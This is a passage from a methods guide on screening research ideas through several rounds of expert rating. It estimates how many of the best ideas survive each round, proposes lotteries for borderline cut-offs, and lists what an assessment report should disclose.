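These figures allow a rough estimate of what happens to the eight best ideas in the batch, meaning those that an unlimited number of similar experts would rate highest. The estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that round 1 keeps the higher-scoring half, and that errors in one round are independent of errors in the others.

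| How many of the eight best ideas remain | Reliability 0.23 | Reliability 0.08 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 (30 ideas left) | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| After round 2 (8 ideas left) | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Even in the better case, nearly half of the eight best ideas never reach round 3. Most are lost in round 2, which has more raters but eliminates a much larger share of ideas. The best idea is more likely to reach round 3 than the other seven, with a chance of about 85% in the better case.

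Four full reviews of every idea would put about 4.3 of the best eight on the shortlist. The plan appears to do slightly better in a third of the time, because each finalist has had six raters instead of four. But this assumes that a five-minute reading is as reliable as a 32-minute one. If the short readings are half as reliable, the plan would shortlist only about 3.5 of the best eight, roughly one fewer than full reviews would, though it would still save 85 hours.

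The averages also don't show which ideas are most at risk. An unusual method may take more than five minutes to understand, and an idea that splits the panel tends to lose to one that everybody mildly likes. Scores of 9, 9, 4 and 4 average 6.5, the same as scores of 7, 7, 6 and 6, but only the first idea has two experts eager to see it done. An organiser who wants a few bold projects could let each round 2 rater send one idea straight to round 3. If all four raters chose ideas that would otherwise have been eliminated, this would add about six and a half hours.

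By round 3, the remaining ideas are more alike, so raters find it harder to tell them apart. Three reviewers' scores would have a correlation of about 0.69 with the underlying score across the whole batch, but perhaps 0.55 among the eight finalists. The full reviews are therefore more useful for finding hidden faults and costs than for ranking the finalists exactly.

### Borderline ideas and lotteries

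Passing borderline ideas while the next round is still short protects good ideas for the least extra time. Sending 36 ideas to round 2 instead of 30 would take four more hours, or about 40 minutes per extra idea. With the higher reliability, it would cut the expected number of the eight best ideas lost in round 1 from 0.9 to 0.5. An extra finalist in round 3 would take 96 minutes.

An organiser with limited reviewing hours eventually has to choose between ideas with nearly the same score. In the Stanford study, a single overall score had a chance variance of about 1.9, even after adjusting for strict and generous reviewers. With four reviewers per idea, the difference between two ideas' average scores would therefore have a standard error of about one point. If the eighth-ranked idea averages 6.2 and the ninth 6.1, those scores don't show that either is better.

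Drawing lots is a reasonable way to choose among ideas that score close to the cut-off. Before seeing any scores, the organiser decides how wide the borderline band will be, for instance half a point on either side of the cut-off. Ideas above the band go through, and the remaining places are filled by lot from the ideas inside it. If there are eight places, with five ideas above the band and six inside it, each of those six has an equal chance of getting one of the three remaining places.

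Filling the last places by lottery selects slightly worse ideas on average, because even a noisy score is a little better than chance. But length, polish and a familiar topic no longer decide which ideas get those places, and nobody has to defend a choice based on a difference of 0.1 points.

Lots are the wrong tool for disagreements that a quick check or a decision about the laboratory's priorities would settle.

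Random selection can also help test the panel's judgement. An organiser who regularly carries out ideas could reserve one place in each batch for an idea drawn at random from those the panel rejected. After several dozen batches, it might be clear whether the panel's favourites turn out better than the ideas it rejected.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes the result of an assessment like this should give readers enough to judge how far to trust it:

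- How many ideas the system generated, how many a person or model removed before the experts saw them, and on what grounds. "Experts rated the ideas highly" means something different if they saw the best 3 of 80.
- Whether anyone tuned the generator to please a model judge, and which judge.
- The raters' fields, experience and pay, and any stake they had in the ideas.
- The full rubric, including the exact wording of the overall question, the minutes per idea and whether raters could search for earlier work.
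- What raters knew about where each idea came from, and whether the proposals had the same format and similar lengths.
- The number of ratings per idea, how the organiser assigned them, and how many the organiser discarded.
- Agreement on all the ideas, before and after any discussion, next to the figure expected by chance. Agreement on a selected subset should come with the size of that subset.
- Every individual score and written reason, if the raters consent, because an average of 5 could come from four 5s or from two 9s and two 1s.
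- The cut-offs, when the organiser set them, and which ideas got through by lot.
- For any model that helped, its version, its instructions and how often its answers changed when the organiser reworded the question or swapped the order of the ideas.
- Which ideas somebody later carried out and what happened, including the failures.
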